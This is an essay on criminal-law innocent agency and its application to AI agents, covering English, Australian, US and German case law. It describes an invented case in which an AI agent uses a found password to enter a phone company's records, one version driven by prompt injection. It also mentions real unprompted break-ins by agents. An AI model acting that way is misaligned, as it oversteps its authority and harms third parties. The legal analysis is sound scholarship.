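# Innocent agents and AI agents: who answers for harm done through something that cannot be blamed

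## Innocent agents and AI agents: the terms and the problem

Innocent agency is a criminal law doctrine about people who commit crimes through someone who is not to blame. For example, a person who kills someone with a letter bomb is guilty of murder, even though an innocent postman delivered it. Courts developed the doctrine for human intermediaries who were children, lacked legal capacity or had been deceived. Lawyers now ask whether it or any related rule fits AI agents.

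An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems with little human direction. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that plans a holiday by picking a destination, booking the flights and perhaps bargaining over the room with the hotel's own agent. An agent may do something that would be a crime or a tort if a person did it. Nobody can prosecute or sue the agent, because it has no legal personality, the standing in law that lets people and companies hold rights and owe duties. Either a person or company answers in its place or nobody does. Making a company answer for its agent also gives it a reason to watch what the agent does, whereas letting it plead ignorance gives it a reason not to find out.

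### Crimes, torts and the guilty mind

English law, whose vocabulary most common-law countries share, distinguishes crimes from torts. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and a court punishes, and the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person sues, usually for money, and must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. One act can be both, so a man who punches a stranger may go to prison for the assault and also owe the stranger damages.

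Most crimes have a physical side and a mental side. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) divides the physical side, the *actus reus*, into conduct, its circumstances and its consequences. In a murder by shooting, firing the gun is the conduct and the death is the consequence. The mental side, the *mens rea*, is the state of mind that the offence requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. A witness who gives false evidence by honest mistake is not guilty of perjury, because the physical side is present but the mental side is not.

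Liability in tort often does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. A defendant is liable in negligence for failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken against foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove fault.

Because companies have no minds, a court will generally convict one only if it can attribute a person's acts and state of mind to the company, or if a statute provides another basis for liability. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised. The system learns that false statements win more business, and makes them. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is an offence. Nobody at the company read the messages, so nobody knew about the false statements. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which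 the Law Commission thinks may be difficult. If an employee had written the messages, the prosecutor could at least have investigated that employee's state of mind.

### Perpetrators, accessories and innocent agents

In an example from the Law Commission's 2007 report, two people agree on a robbery, and one approaches the victim with a knife while the other keeps watch. *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, defines a perpetrator as someone who performs or causes the physical elements of the offence with the required mens rea, and an accessory as someone who assists or encourages the offence. The robber with the knife is therefore the perpetrator, and the lookout is an accessory. (Lawyers usually call the perpetrator the "principal", but in agency law that word means the person on whose behalf an agent acts.) An Act of 1861 lets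 courts punish accessories as if they were perpetrators, so the difference lies mostly in what the prosecution has to prove. An accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it one. Since the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *R v Jogee*, foreseeing that the other person might commit the crime has counted only as evidence of intention, though sometimes as powerful evidence.

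An accessory is guilty of the perpetrator's offence, so there must be such an offence. vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* gives the example of someone who supplies a torch for a burglary. If the burglar changes his mind and stays at home, the supplier is not an accessory, because no burglary took place. The supplier may still be guilty under the Serious Crime Act 2007, which created separate offences of encouraging or assisting a crime, whether or not the crime follows. Prosecutors do not always have to identify the perpetrator, but someone must have committed the offence. If a go-between did the physical act without the mens rea, there may be no offence for the planner to be an accessory to. A planner could then escape liability by picking a helper too young or too ill-informed to be guilty.

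Innocent agency prevents that escape. If the person who physically does the act is under ten, legally insane or without the necessary mens rea, typically because they don't know the facts, courts treat the person behind the act as the perpetrator. A summary for law students from Oxford University Press describes this as using another person as a tool and gives the example of a letter bomb. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who compared the physical actor to a puppet. English courts applied the doctrine to a poisoning in *R v Michael*, and it still rests on judges' decisions. The Law Commission proposed in 2007 to put it into a statute. According to its *Assisting and Encouraging Crime/ Participating in Crime* project page, the government accepted the recommendations but will not implement them.

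A machine is an intermediary too, if that word covers any person, animal or machine through which someone does harm. The criminal-law scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed a model in which an AI program is the innocent agent and its programmer or user is the perpetrator. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) sets out this model alongside two others. The model fits clearly enough when somebody wanted the crime, but much less clearly when the programmer built a general-purpose system, the user asked for something lawful, and the system did something criminal while carrying out the request.

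### Who controls what

The developer of an AI agent trains or builds the system. The deployer puts it to work and can set what it is allowed to do and how it is supervised. The user gives it a particular task. One company may fill all three roles, but supply chains are often longer. The Law Commission lists data collection, training, fine-tuning, building the surrounding software, testing, release and monitoring as steps that may each be done by a different firm, sometimes in a different country.

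A developer chooses the training data, the tests, the requests that the model should refuse and, as Krook points out, standing instructions that run in the background of every task. It usually knows little about the customer's office. The deployer sets up oversight by deciding which accounts and passwords the agent can reach, which actions need a human's approval, what the logs record and who can stop the agent. A user words the task and decides whether to read the result.

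Different parties can control an AI system's design and its use. In the Law Commission's example of a medical diagnosis system, the healthcare provider can stop using the tool at any time but may have had little say in how it works, while the firm that prepared the data may have had significant influence over the system but never meets a patient. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Kolt warns that making blame the main criterion would invite designers and operators to absolve themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy. A deployer will often be among those best placed to prevent harm, since the limits it sets on the agent's permissions may be the last safeguard against the agent accessing somebody else's computer.

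### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control. A machine that keeps learning while in use behaves in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict, so neither has enough control to be held responsible for everything it does. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machine causes.

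One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery.

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, and the argument is stronger for blame than for compensation. Negligence does not require anyone to predict the particular act. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Some risk to an infant who shares a floor with a robot is foreseeable, however small and whatever the mechanism, even if the makers might say that no such injury had happened in testing. Their better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. If that defence succeeds, the family recovers nothing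 in negligence. In tort, then, much of the gap consists of harms that occur despite reasonable care. The Law Commission adds that this is not necessarily a defect, because the law already leaves many harms with nobody liable for them.

A group of English barristers is more confident still. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the statement, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harms that an AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Very few cases have tested this in court so far, and the statement covers only private law. The gap is hardest to argue away in criminal law. When an agent goes beyond a lawful instruction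 and does what would be a crime, Krook finds mens rea in neither the user nor the developer, so nobody can be convicted unless some other human knowingly helped.

Matthias also doubted that supervision could help much. He observed that some machines are too fast for a human to check or have information the human lacks, and that if an expert could supervise every machine, nobody would need the machines. This is a fair objection to checking each step, but it applies less to withholding a password or blocking a connection, which a deployer can do once, in advance, without guessing what the agent will try next.

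In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe an AI system's autonomy as a shield for its user, deployer and developer, because it obscures the foreseeability and intent that the usual doctrines depend on. Kolt discusses a sharper form of this worry, that operators could avoid liability by failing to control the programs they operate.

### One intrusion, four versions

An invented case makes the choices easier to see. A debt-collection firm tells its AI agent to find debtors' current addresses. The agent comes across a password, uses it to enter a telephone company's customer records and copies out the addresses. An AI company is the developer, the firm is the deployer, and the manager who typed in the task is the user. In England a person who did the same, knowing that the access was unauthorised, would commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and the telephone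 company or its customers might also sue. The intrusion stays the same in what follows, while the human part in it changes:

- (A) The manager ordered the agent to enter the records.
- (B) The manager suspected that the agent might do such a thing and avoided finding out.
- (C) Nobody at the firm expected it.
- (D) An outsider planted instructions where the agent would read them, and the agent followed them.

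An attribution rule is a legal rule for deciding whose act a harm is, or who is liable for it. In version A, the manager has the mens rea but never touched the records, and the agent accessed them but has no mens rea. A useful rule has to combine the manager's mens rea and the agent's act into one crime. It also has to work if the manager gave only the order and the agent found the password and the way in by itself, and it has to determine whether the firm is guilty along with the manager.

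Version B tests what counts as knowing. The manager suspects a problem but has deliberately avoided finding out whether the suspicion is right. If only actual knowledge counts, a manager's easiest defence is to switch off the logs. But treating every suspicion as knowledge would make criminals of managers who are only vaguely aware, as most people now are, that software does unexpected things. A useful rule has to fall between these two and depend on something a court can establish from evidence.

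There is no guilty mind in version C, but the telephone company has still suffered a loss. The scenario is realistic, since AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026 without being told to. A useful rule must determine whether the telephone company, the firm or the developer bears the loss. It must also determine whether having limited the agent's access and read its logs improves the firm's position.

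The outsider in version D resembles the sender of the letter bomb, except that the victim may never learn who the outsider was. Security researchers call the technique prompt injection: the agent reads a web page or an e-mail and treats text hidden there as a command. A useful rule has to make the outsider answer for the harm without automatically releasing a firm that let its agent follow instructions from any page it opened. The Taskforce's statement treats misuse by an outsider differently from autonomous action by the system. Whittaker, a lawyer in the expert group that supported the drafting, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a company that builds or deploys an AI system will probably not answer for what a malicious outsider does with it, unless the system is plainly dangerous, but probably will answer when the system acts autonomously and the harm was foreseeable. Version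 D is hard to place because an agent that follows planted instructions is partly being misused by an outsider and partly acting autonomously.

The telephone company cannot tell the four versions apart, because in each one it sees only a working password and a series of queries. The evidence that would distinguish an order from a suspicion, or an accident from an attack, is in the firm's messages and the agent's logs, and the firm largely decides whether those logs exist.

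## R v Michael: poison given by an unknowing child

In 1840 Catherine Michael stood trial in London for murdering her nine-month-old son George, who lived with a nurse called Sarah Stephens. Michael had given the nurse about an ounce of laudanum, a solution of opium in alcohol, told her it was medicine and asked her to give the baby a teaspoonful every night. (These details come from Lexplug's brief of the case, mistitled *People v. Acosta*.) The nurse thought the baby needed no medicine and, according to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael argued that the boy, not she, had caused the death. The court disagreed and convicted her of murder.

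The baby died as Michael intended, but little else went as she had planned. The nurse ignored her instructions, and a child whom Michael had not instructed gave the baby the poison.

### The elements of the doctrine

The conviction first required an intermediary who was not guilty. Under the common law of the time, a child under seven could not commit a crime, and in any case the boy did not know what was in the bottle. If the nurse had recognised the laudanum and given it to the baby anyway, the result would have been different. The High Court of Australia explained in *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), a drugs case, that an intermediary who acts with a guilty mind may be the perpetrator, and the person behind the act an accessory.

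The prosecution also had to show that Michael's own act caused the death. A footnote in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) gives Glanville Williams's explanation. Someone who has done the last thing they intended to do causes the result, even if another person's act is the immediate cause, so long as nobody in between chose to commit the crime. Michael did the last thing she intended to do when she handed over the bottle. The nurse and the boy both made choices after that, but neither chose to poison anyone.

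The last element was Michael's mens rea. When she handed over the bottle, she intended to kill the baby. If she had honestly believed that it held medicine, the same events would have been an accident.

In a 1972 working paper, which the High Court of Australia quoted, the Law Commission defined innocent agency as intentionally causing an innocent person to carry out the external elements of an offence. Michael's case fits this definition a little awkwardly because she never intended the boy to do anything, but the court did not let her benefit from the accident. The much older case of *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573) went further. A man gave his wife a poisoned apple, she passed it to their daughter, and the daughter died. He was guilty of murder although he had not intended to harm his daughter. His wife, who did not know about the poison, was innocent. So the person behind the act need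 not foresee how the harm will happen, as long as he intended a harm of that kind.

### Children, insanity and mistakes

Children older than the boy in *Michael* raised a harder problem. The common law presumed that a child between seven and fourteen was incapable of crime, but it let the prosecution prove otherwise. In *R v Manley* (1844), a larceny case, the court remarked that a child in this age range could be another person's innocent agent if nobody showed that the child acted with mischievous intent. The decision did not depend on this remark, and Alldridge considers it weak authority. His own example is Fagin, the gang leader in Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, who sends small boys out to steal handkerchiefs. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale would have treated Fagin as someone who aids a theft. Since the early nineteenth century, the accepted view has been that Fagin himself steals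 whenever one of the boys takes something.

Textbooks cite *R v Tyler and Price* (1838) as an example of an insane innocent agent. An admittedly insane man gathered a mob and killed a constable while leading it. The defendants had helped him and knew of his deadly purpose, and the court convicted them as perpetrators. Alldridge denies that this has anything to do with innocent agency. Judges at the time counted everyone who assembled for a felony that led to a killing as a perpetrator, and he finds it very doubtful that a madman leading a mob was the mob's agent. His view is more convincing, since the people in the crowd were following the man they had supposedly used. East's treatise *Pleas of the Crown* (1803) gives a clearer example, which the High Court of Australia quoted: a person who procures a lunatic to kill someone is the murderer, and the lunatic is merely an instrument.

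Adults of sound mind can be innocent agents if they are mistaken about the facts. In *R v Butt* (1884), an employee gave false information to his employer's bookkeeper, who entered it in the accounts in good faith. The court convicted the employee of falsifying the accounts as if he had written the entry himself.

*R v Cogan and Leak* (1976) is the best-known modern case and the most disputed. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, having led him to believe that she consented when she did not. A jury convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction, which left Leak as an accessory to a rape of which nobody was guilty. It did so because the jury had accepted that Cogan believed she was consenting, and the law then treated an honest belief as a defence even if it was unreasonable.

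The court still upheld Leak's conviction. It reasoned that the wife had been raped, whatever Cogan believed, and that Leak had procured the rape. It added that the prosecution could have charged Leak as the perpetrator, acting through Cogan as an innocent agent. This remark drew a lot of criticism. In 1976 English law held that a husband could not rape his own wife, so if Cogan's act counted as Leak's, it would not be rape. The court answered that the law presumed a wife's consent only to sex with her husband, not with a friend he sent in his place. Because Leak's conviction rested on his having procured the rape, the case supports innocent agency less strongly than its fame suggests.

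### White v Ridley: trying to stop the shipment

In *White v Ridley* (1978), a man used an airline as an innocent agent to send drugs to Australia. According to Student Law Notes' *White v Ridley (1978) 140 CLR 342*, he then tried to stop the transport and failed. Australia's highest court upheld his conviction for importing the drugs. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency*, part of an official guide to the federal Criminal Code, cites the case for the rule that an importer who uses an unwitting carrier has committed the whole offence once the carrier enters the country with the drugs, whatever the importer wants at that moment.

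The law is more lenient towards an accessory who has second thoughts. The report of *Rex v Saunders and Archer* already states that someone who orders a killing, but then tells the killer not to go through with it, is not an accessory if the killer does so anyway. Private repentance is not enough. *The Defence of Withdrawal* (Brookbanks, 2016) lists the conditions that a New Zealand judge set in *R v Pink*, a robbery case. An accessory must give all the principal offenders unequivocal notice of withdrawal, by words or actions, and must take all reasonable steps to undo the effects of what he has already done. Brookbanks cites *White v Ridley* on situations where effective withdrawal has become impossible.

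There is good reason to treat the two situations differently. A hired killer who ignores a change of instructions has himself decided to kill, but an airline that carries on with a delivery has made no decision about drugs it does not know are there. A sender who tells the airline he has repented achieves nothing unless the parcel is stopped.

English law is stricter still. Krebs (2024) explains in *Withdrawal from Attempts?* that accessories can escape liability by withdrawing, but perpetrators cannot once they have gone beyond preparation and begun an attempt. In one of her examples, someone leaves a bottle of poison for a victim, then grabs it away just as the victim is about to swallow. That person is still liable for attempted murder. Krebs argues that English courts could and should let such a person off, as German courts do. Innocent agency makes the person behind the act a perpetrator,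 so the harsher rule applies to them too.

Someone who sends an AI agent to commit a crime is in much the same position as the sender of the parcel, except that the agent may finish in minutes. If he changes his mind, a stop command helps him only if it takes effect before the agent commits the crime, and even then he may be guilty of an attempt. He therefore has a strong reason to make sure the stop command works, but the rule gives no such reason to people who never meant the agent to do harm.

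The question in *Pinkstone* was whether someone else's intervention had broken the chain of causation. In October 1999 Anthony Pinkstone gave the airline Ansett two boxes in Sydney to carry to Perth. One held a safe containing 725 grams of methylamphetamine. Police officers in Perth borrowed Ansett uniforms, worked at the cargo counter and handed that box to the man who came for it. Pinkstone argued that the police had made the delivery, so he had only attempted to supply the drug, an offence with half the maximum sentence for supply. Two judges in the High Court of Australia agreed that the officer's handing over of the box could not count as Pinkstone's act, because the police were acting to incriminate him. Pinkstone still lost, because the statute defined "supply" to include sending, and Ansett had already unwittingly flown the drug to Perth and unloaded it.

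The same two judges also objected to the word "agent". In private law, an agent has authority to bind a principal in dealings with other people. Ansett had no such authority, only a contract to carry a box. The judges preferred "innocent instrument", as one of the judges in *White v Ridley* had done. The distinction also matters for AI agents, which may be innocent agents in the criminal law's sense, agents in the private law's sense, both or neither.

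### Alldridge's objection

Alldridge thinks criminal law would be better off without the doctrine of innocent agency. He distinguishes crimes of causing a result, such as murder or criminal damage, from crimes of doing a particular thing, such as rape, theft or burglary. In his view, result crimes don't need the doctrine. Michael handed over the bottle intending to kill the baby, and handing it over caused the baby's death. The boy was a link in the chain of causes, like a driver who cannot brake in time when somebody pushes a victim in front of the car.

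In a conduct crime, the intermediary does what the law forbids, while the person behind the act does something else. To convict that person as the perpetrator, the prosecution must allege that he did something he did not do. Cogan performed the act that the prosecution called rape, and Fagin took no handkerchiefs himself. Alldridge sees this as a breach of the principle of legality, under which courts may punish people only for what the law has clearly forbidden, not for other acts that are equally bad.

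He takes burglary as an example. English law defines it in terms of entering a building as a trespasser. A burglar might send in a child, a trained monkey or, as Alldridge already suggested in 1990, a robot, but it doesn't follow that the burglar has entered. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911) a court had to decide whether a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had entered the land himself, and held that he had not. (The two leading textbooks on theft take a different view of burglary.)

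The doctrine also obscures when the defendant must have the guilty mind. Mens rea and the forbidden act normally have to coincide in time. If Fagin sends a boy out in the morning and is asleep when the boy takes a handkerchief, Fagin has no relevant state of mind at the moment of the theft. The court has to look back to his state of mind when he sent the boy out. Alldridge points out that this is how courts judge accessories, so calling Fagin a perpetrator hides the fact that the court is judging him as it would an accessory.

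The American scholar Sanford Kadish had already argued in 1985 that the doctrine's difficulties with such crimes are technical. If the law may punish someone for helping a guilty perpetrator, he saw no moral reason to spare someone who causes an unwitting person to do the same act. This is a fair point about what such people deserve, but it does not answer the legality objection, which concerns whether the law gave warning. The legislature could answer it better by stating openly that anyone who causes another to do the forbidden act is guilty. The prosecution then alleges only that Fagin caused a taking, which is true. Alldridge concedes that such provisions meet the legality objection. He also reads the Model Penal Code's version as settling the problem of timing, because it requires the mens rea when the agent is sent out.

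He still regards these provisions as superfluous. In his scheme, Leak and Fagin would be accessories to a wrongful act, and Cogan's mistake or the boys' age would be a personal excuse that Leak and Fagin could not rely on. That works well for human intermediaries but poorly for machines, because it requires somebody to have broken a rule, even if they have an excuse, and the criminal law's rules are addressed to people. If software does the act, liability must rest on either ordinary causation or a statute about causing.

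### Where the doctrine stops

Some offences can be committed only by a particular class of person. Australia's Attorney-General's Department gives the example of an outsider who threatens a federal official into abusing his office. A court can attribute the official's conduct to the outsider, but it cannot make the outsider an official, so an essential element of the offence is missing. Other offences, such as rape in *Cogan and Leak*, have traditionally required the offender to do the act in person. The Law Commission's draft Criminal Code of 1989 would have removed both limits in England and Wales, but Parliament never enacted it.

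Intermediaries who half understand what they are doing raise a different problem. The draft Code gave the example of D, who encourages E to trip P. D knows that P has a bone condition and wants him to break a leg, while E expects a bruise at most. P's leg breaks. E is guilty of recklessly causing harm, and under the draft D would have been guilty of intentionally causing serious harm. English courts once refused to convict an absent instigator of a graver crime than the perpetrator had committed. In *R v Richards* (1974) a woman hired two men to beat up her husband, and they hurt him less than she had intended. The Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to match theirs. The House of Lords disapproved that decision in *R v Howe* (1987), so a court can now convict the instigator of the graver crime. Alldridge accepts many of the results but rejects the idea that a half-guilty person is a kind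 of innocent agent.

In English law, the doctrine of innocent agency does not cover an intermediary who understands everything and acts freely, though some other legal systems accept control over the intermediary as a substitute for innocence. An AI agent can never be even partly guilty in law. It may log that a password appears to belong to somebody else and then immediately use it. A prosecutor might use that log entry as evidence of what the people reading the logs knew, but the entry would not make the agent guilty or break the chain of causation as a person's informed decision can.

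### Three statutes and a machine

The American Law Institute drafted the Model Penal Code as a template for US states. Under section 2.06(2)(a), as Alldridge sets it out, a person is accountable for another's conduct if, with the culpability that the offence requires, he causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it. An AI agent is innocent in the sense that nobody can convict it, but it is not a person, a word the Code uses for human beings and, where relevant, companies and associations. Courts are reluctant to stretch criminal statutes to a defendant's disadvantage, so the prosecutor would have to argue that the defendant committed the offence by his own conduct, using the AI agent as a tool.

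This usually ought to work for result crimes, but the wording leaves room for argument. The English draft Code of 1989 also covered only acts done by another person, which left out animals. Suppose someone releases a poisonous snake where it is likely to kill an enemy, and it does. Alldridge would convict him of murder on ordinary principles of causation. But the drafters had assumed that a court needed a special provision to convict someone like Michael. If they were right, it is hard to see how a court could convict the person who released the snake without one for animals. A defence lawyer could make the same argument about AI agents.

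Section 11.3 of the Australian Criminal Code has the same gap, because the intermediary must be a person. It applies to someone who "procures conduct of another person" that would have been an offence if the procurer had engaged in it, and who has the required fault in relation to every physical element. In other respects the section makes prosecution easier. The Attorney-General's Department notes that prosecutors need not prove the intermediary's innocence, and that they can combine the conduct of two people into one offence. For example, if A posts a fraudulent order and sends an unwitting helper to collect the goods, A's deception and the helper's collection together make up the crime of obtaining by deception.

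The US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), suits a machine much better. It punishes as a perpetrator anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he or another person did it directly. The section does not require a person to do the act, so an AI agent that transfers money or copies a file fits the wording, unless a court holds that only people can perform acts. The words "or another" also appear to cover offences that only a particular class of people can commit, whereas the Australian section depends on whether the procurer personally could have committed the offence. The Model Penal Code falls between the two: someone outside the class can be guilty through another's conduct unless that would defeat the purpose of the restriction.

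The statutes also differ over the mental state they require of the person behind the act. The federal statute is among the stricter, since it requires him to cause the act wilfully. Procuring, in the Australian section, means intentionally bringing the conduct about. The Model Penal Code requires only the culpability that the offence itself requires, which may be recklessness. Alldridge dislikes the doctrine but agrees with the Code on this point, and sees no reason why the doctrine should not extend to reckless damage. So the wording that most easily covers an AI agent requires a state of mind that a careless or incurious deployer will often lack.

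### The debt collector's agent

In version A of the debt-collection case, the manager orders the AI agent to enter the telephone company's records. All the elements are present, because the agent is not guilty of anything, the order leads to the intrusion, and the manager intends it and knows that nobody has authorised it. He does not escape liability because the agent found the password by itself, any more than Michael did because a child happened to find the bottle. He is liable even if he was asleep when the agent got in, provided he had the necessary intention and knowledge when he gave the order.

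In version A, an English prosecutor would hardly need the doctrine of innocent agency. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The manager did that himself when he set the agent to work. This wording avoids Alldridge's problem because the prosecution can truthfully describe what the manager did. Whether the firm is also guilty depends on the separate rules for attributing a manager's acts and state of mind to a company, because innocent agency links the manager only to the machine.

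In version B the manager suspects that the agent may break in somewhere and deliberately avoids finding out. The result depends on the offence. Section 1 requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. English courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately shuts his eyes to the obvious as knowing what he would have seen, but a general suspicion that software misbehaves falls well short of that. The prosecution would also have to prove that he intended the agent to gain unauthorised access, which he may not have done if he hoped nothing would go wrong. Criminal damage requires only recklessness, so if the agent had overloaded and wrecked some of the telephone company's equipment, the manager could be guilty if he was aware of that risk and unreasonably took it. On the Australian and federal wording he might still not be liable, because he did not intend the agent to cause the damage.

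Version C fails because nobody at the firm ordered, expected or suspected the intrusion, so there is no guilty mind to combine with what the agent did. Krook reaches the same result for a user whose AI agent goes beyond a lawful instruction. Carelessness is not enough. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor gave his driver negligent directions, and the driver followed them without being careless himself. The court acquitted the conductor of aiding and abetting careless driving. Alldridge thinks this was right, and that Parliament could make careless behaviour by people other than drivers a crime if it became a serious problem.

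The firm in version C might also have been careless, perhaps by giving the agent far more access than it needed, but under this doctrine that carelessness would not count against the firm. Reading the logs could even make the manager's position worse. If he learns from them that the agent has already broken into somebody's system and he sends it out again unchanged, he can no longer say that he did not expect a break-in, and he has moved from version C to version B.

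## The Cat King case: when the person used is also to blame

In July 1986 a German policeman, R, tried to kill a woman because two people had convinced him that a being called the Cat King demanded it. Kretschmer (2020) reprints the court's account in *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)*. R was easily led and in love with one of the two, a woman called H. She and the other, a man called P, used play-acting, feigned clairvoyance and mystical rites to make R believe in the Cat King, who had supposedly embodied evil for thousands of years and threatened the world. At first they did this for their own amusement. Then H learned that a former boyfriend had married. Out of hatred and jealousy she decided to have his wife killed, and P, who wanted to be rid of a rival, went along with it.

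H told R that the Cat King wanted the wife as a human sacrifice and would otherwise kill millions of people. R saw that this would be murder and looked for a way out, but H and P assured him that the ban on killing did not apply to a divine mission. He went to the woman's flower shop, pretended to want roses and stabbed her from behind with a knife that P had given him. When other people came to help her, he fled, expecting her to die, but she survived. The trial court sentenced H and P to life imprisonment for attempted murder, and it sentenced R to nine years and ordered him to be placed in a psychiatric hospital.

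An English court would have had trouble calling R an innocent agent, because he knew he was killing someone who had done nothing wrong. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1988 that he was guilty. Even if the Cat King had existed, German law would not have let R kill an innocent person to save others, since it does not weigh lives against each other. R was therefore mistaken about what the law allowed, and he could have avoided the mistake. An avoidable mistake about the law may reduce the sentence, but it does not excuse the offender.

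Kretschmer thinks the court was wrong here. Its reasoning would have let R go free if the Cat King had asked him only to smash a picture, because the law allows people to damage property to save lives. Kretschmer would give superstition no legal effect and treat R as having diminished capacity. On either view R was responsible for the stabbing, and the court still had to decide how to classify the roles of H and P.

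### Control over the act

Section 25(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence personally or "through another". The Code does not define "through another", and the usual starting point is the work of Claus Roxin, who died in 2025. In *Das Strafrecht nach Claus Roxin*, Greco (2025) describes him as something like the worldwide face of German criminal law scholarship. In Roxin's theory, a perpetrator controls the act, while instigators and helpers contribute to an act that somebody else controls.

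Koch (2008), in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB*, sets out Roxin's three ways to control an act that another person carries out. The first is superior knowledge, as when a doctor hands a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is a painkiller. The second is coercion, and the third is command of an organisation in which somebody is certain to carry out the order. In all three, the person behind the act must intend the offence and know the facts that give him control.

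Superior knowledge covers much of what English lawyers call innocent agency, and it can also apply when the person used is the victim. In a 1983 case, a man convinced a woman that he came from the planet Sirius and that a new body was waiting for her in a hotel on Lake Geneva. On his advice, she took out life insurance in his favour and dropped a running hairdryer into her bath. She survived because the hairdryer was faulty. The court convicted him of attempting to murder her through her own act.

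In most such cases the intermediary is innocent and the person behind the act is in control, but one can be true without the other. Koch reports the prevailing view that anyone who gets a child under 14 to commit an offence has control, because the child cannot be guilty. Under a more recent ruling, which Eisele (2024) discusses in *Strafrecht AT*, the child's innocence is not enough, and the instigator is a perpetrator only if he actually steers what happens.

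The Cat King case raised the opposite problem because the intermediary was guilty. Many German scholars held that someone who answers for his own crime cannot be another person's tool, so H and P could only be instigators. The court rejected any rigid rule and considered the extent of R's mistake and how strongly H and P had influenced him. They had created his delusion and used it to start and direct the attack, which made him their tool even though he was to blame. According to Koch, this was the first time the court had recognised a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator".

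Whether H and P counted as instigators or perpetrators affected the result, although German law sets the same range of punishment for both. Stabbing an unsuspecting victim from behind can turn manslaughter into murder, but nobody could prove that H and P had intended R to do it that way. As instigators, Kretschmer explains, they would have been liable only in connection with manslaughter, but as perpetrators they were guilty of attempted murder because of their own base motives.

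Koch agrees with the court, arguing that R was beyond the reach of the law's commands and that H's power over him was no weaker because another man might have seen through the story. Kretschmer replies that a court cannot punish R as a free agent and also call him an unfree tool, and that a test based on the strength of the influence makes the outcome hard to predict. The second objection is stronger. H and P chose the victim and set the deadline, and P supplied the knife, so few people would call them mere advisers. But the decision gives little guidance for cases with a weaker influence or a less elaborate lie.

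### From the Berlin Wall to the boardroom

Roxin worked out the organisational route in the early 1960s, with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in mind. Nobody had deceived the people who carried out the orders to kill, and most of them were not under the kind of threat that would excuse them. In Roxin's view, the official at the desk still controlled the killing because any subordinate who refused would be replaced by another.

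In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice applied this idea to members of the East German leadership, whose border guards had shot people trying to escape. The trial court had treated the leaders as instigators, and the prosecutors wanted them convicted as joint perpetrators. The Federal Court held instead that they had killed through the guards, even though the guards were also fully responsible. It reasoned that in some organisations an order sets off regular procedures that lead almost automatically to the crime. A leader who knows this, exploits his subordinates' unconditional readiness to obey, and wants the result as his own is a perpetrator. The court added that responsibility often grows with distance from the scene of the crime.

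Roxin (2006), in *El dominio de organización como forma independiente de autoría mediata*, listed four conditions for this kind of control: power to give orders, an organisation that has detached itself from the law, interchangeable subordinates, and subordinates who are much readier than other people to commit the crime. Peru's supreme court used the same four conditions in 2009 when it convicted former president Alberto Fujimori. The court considered it enough that only part of the state, such as the army or the secret service, had abandoned the law.

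The German court dropped the condition about detachment from the law and said that its approach could also settle who is responsible for crimes in commercial companies. Kretschmer and most of the scholars he cites reject that step. A subordinate in a dictatorship or the Mafia obeys out of fear and conformity, and expects no punishment for the crime itself. An employee of Siemens or Volkswagen can refuse an illegal order, and employment law protects her if the company retaliates. She is legally expected to refuse, so her boss cannot count on her to carry out the order automatically. Kretschmer also suspects that courts like the doctrine because it can be hard to prove who instigated what in a large organisation, which is a poor reason to redefine what a perpetrator is.

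### Katanga at the International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a similar provision. Article 25(3)(a) covers people who commit a crime alone, together with others or through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Under that wording, someone can commit a crime through a person who is also to blame, which was the point disputed in Germany over the Cat King case.

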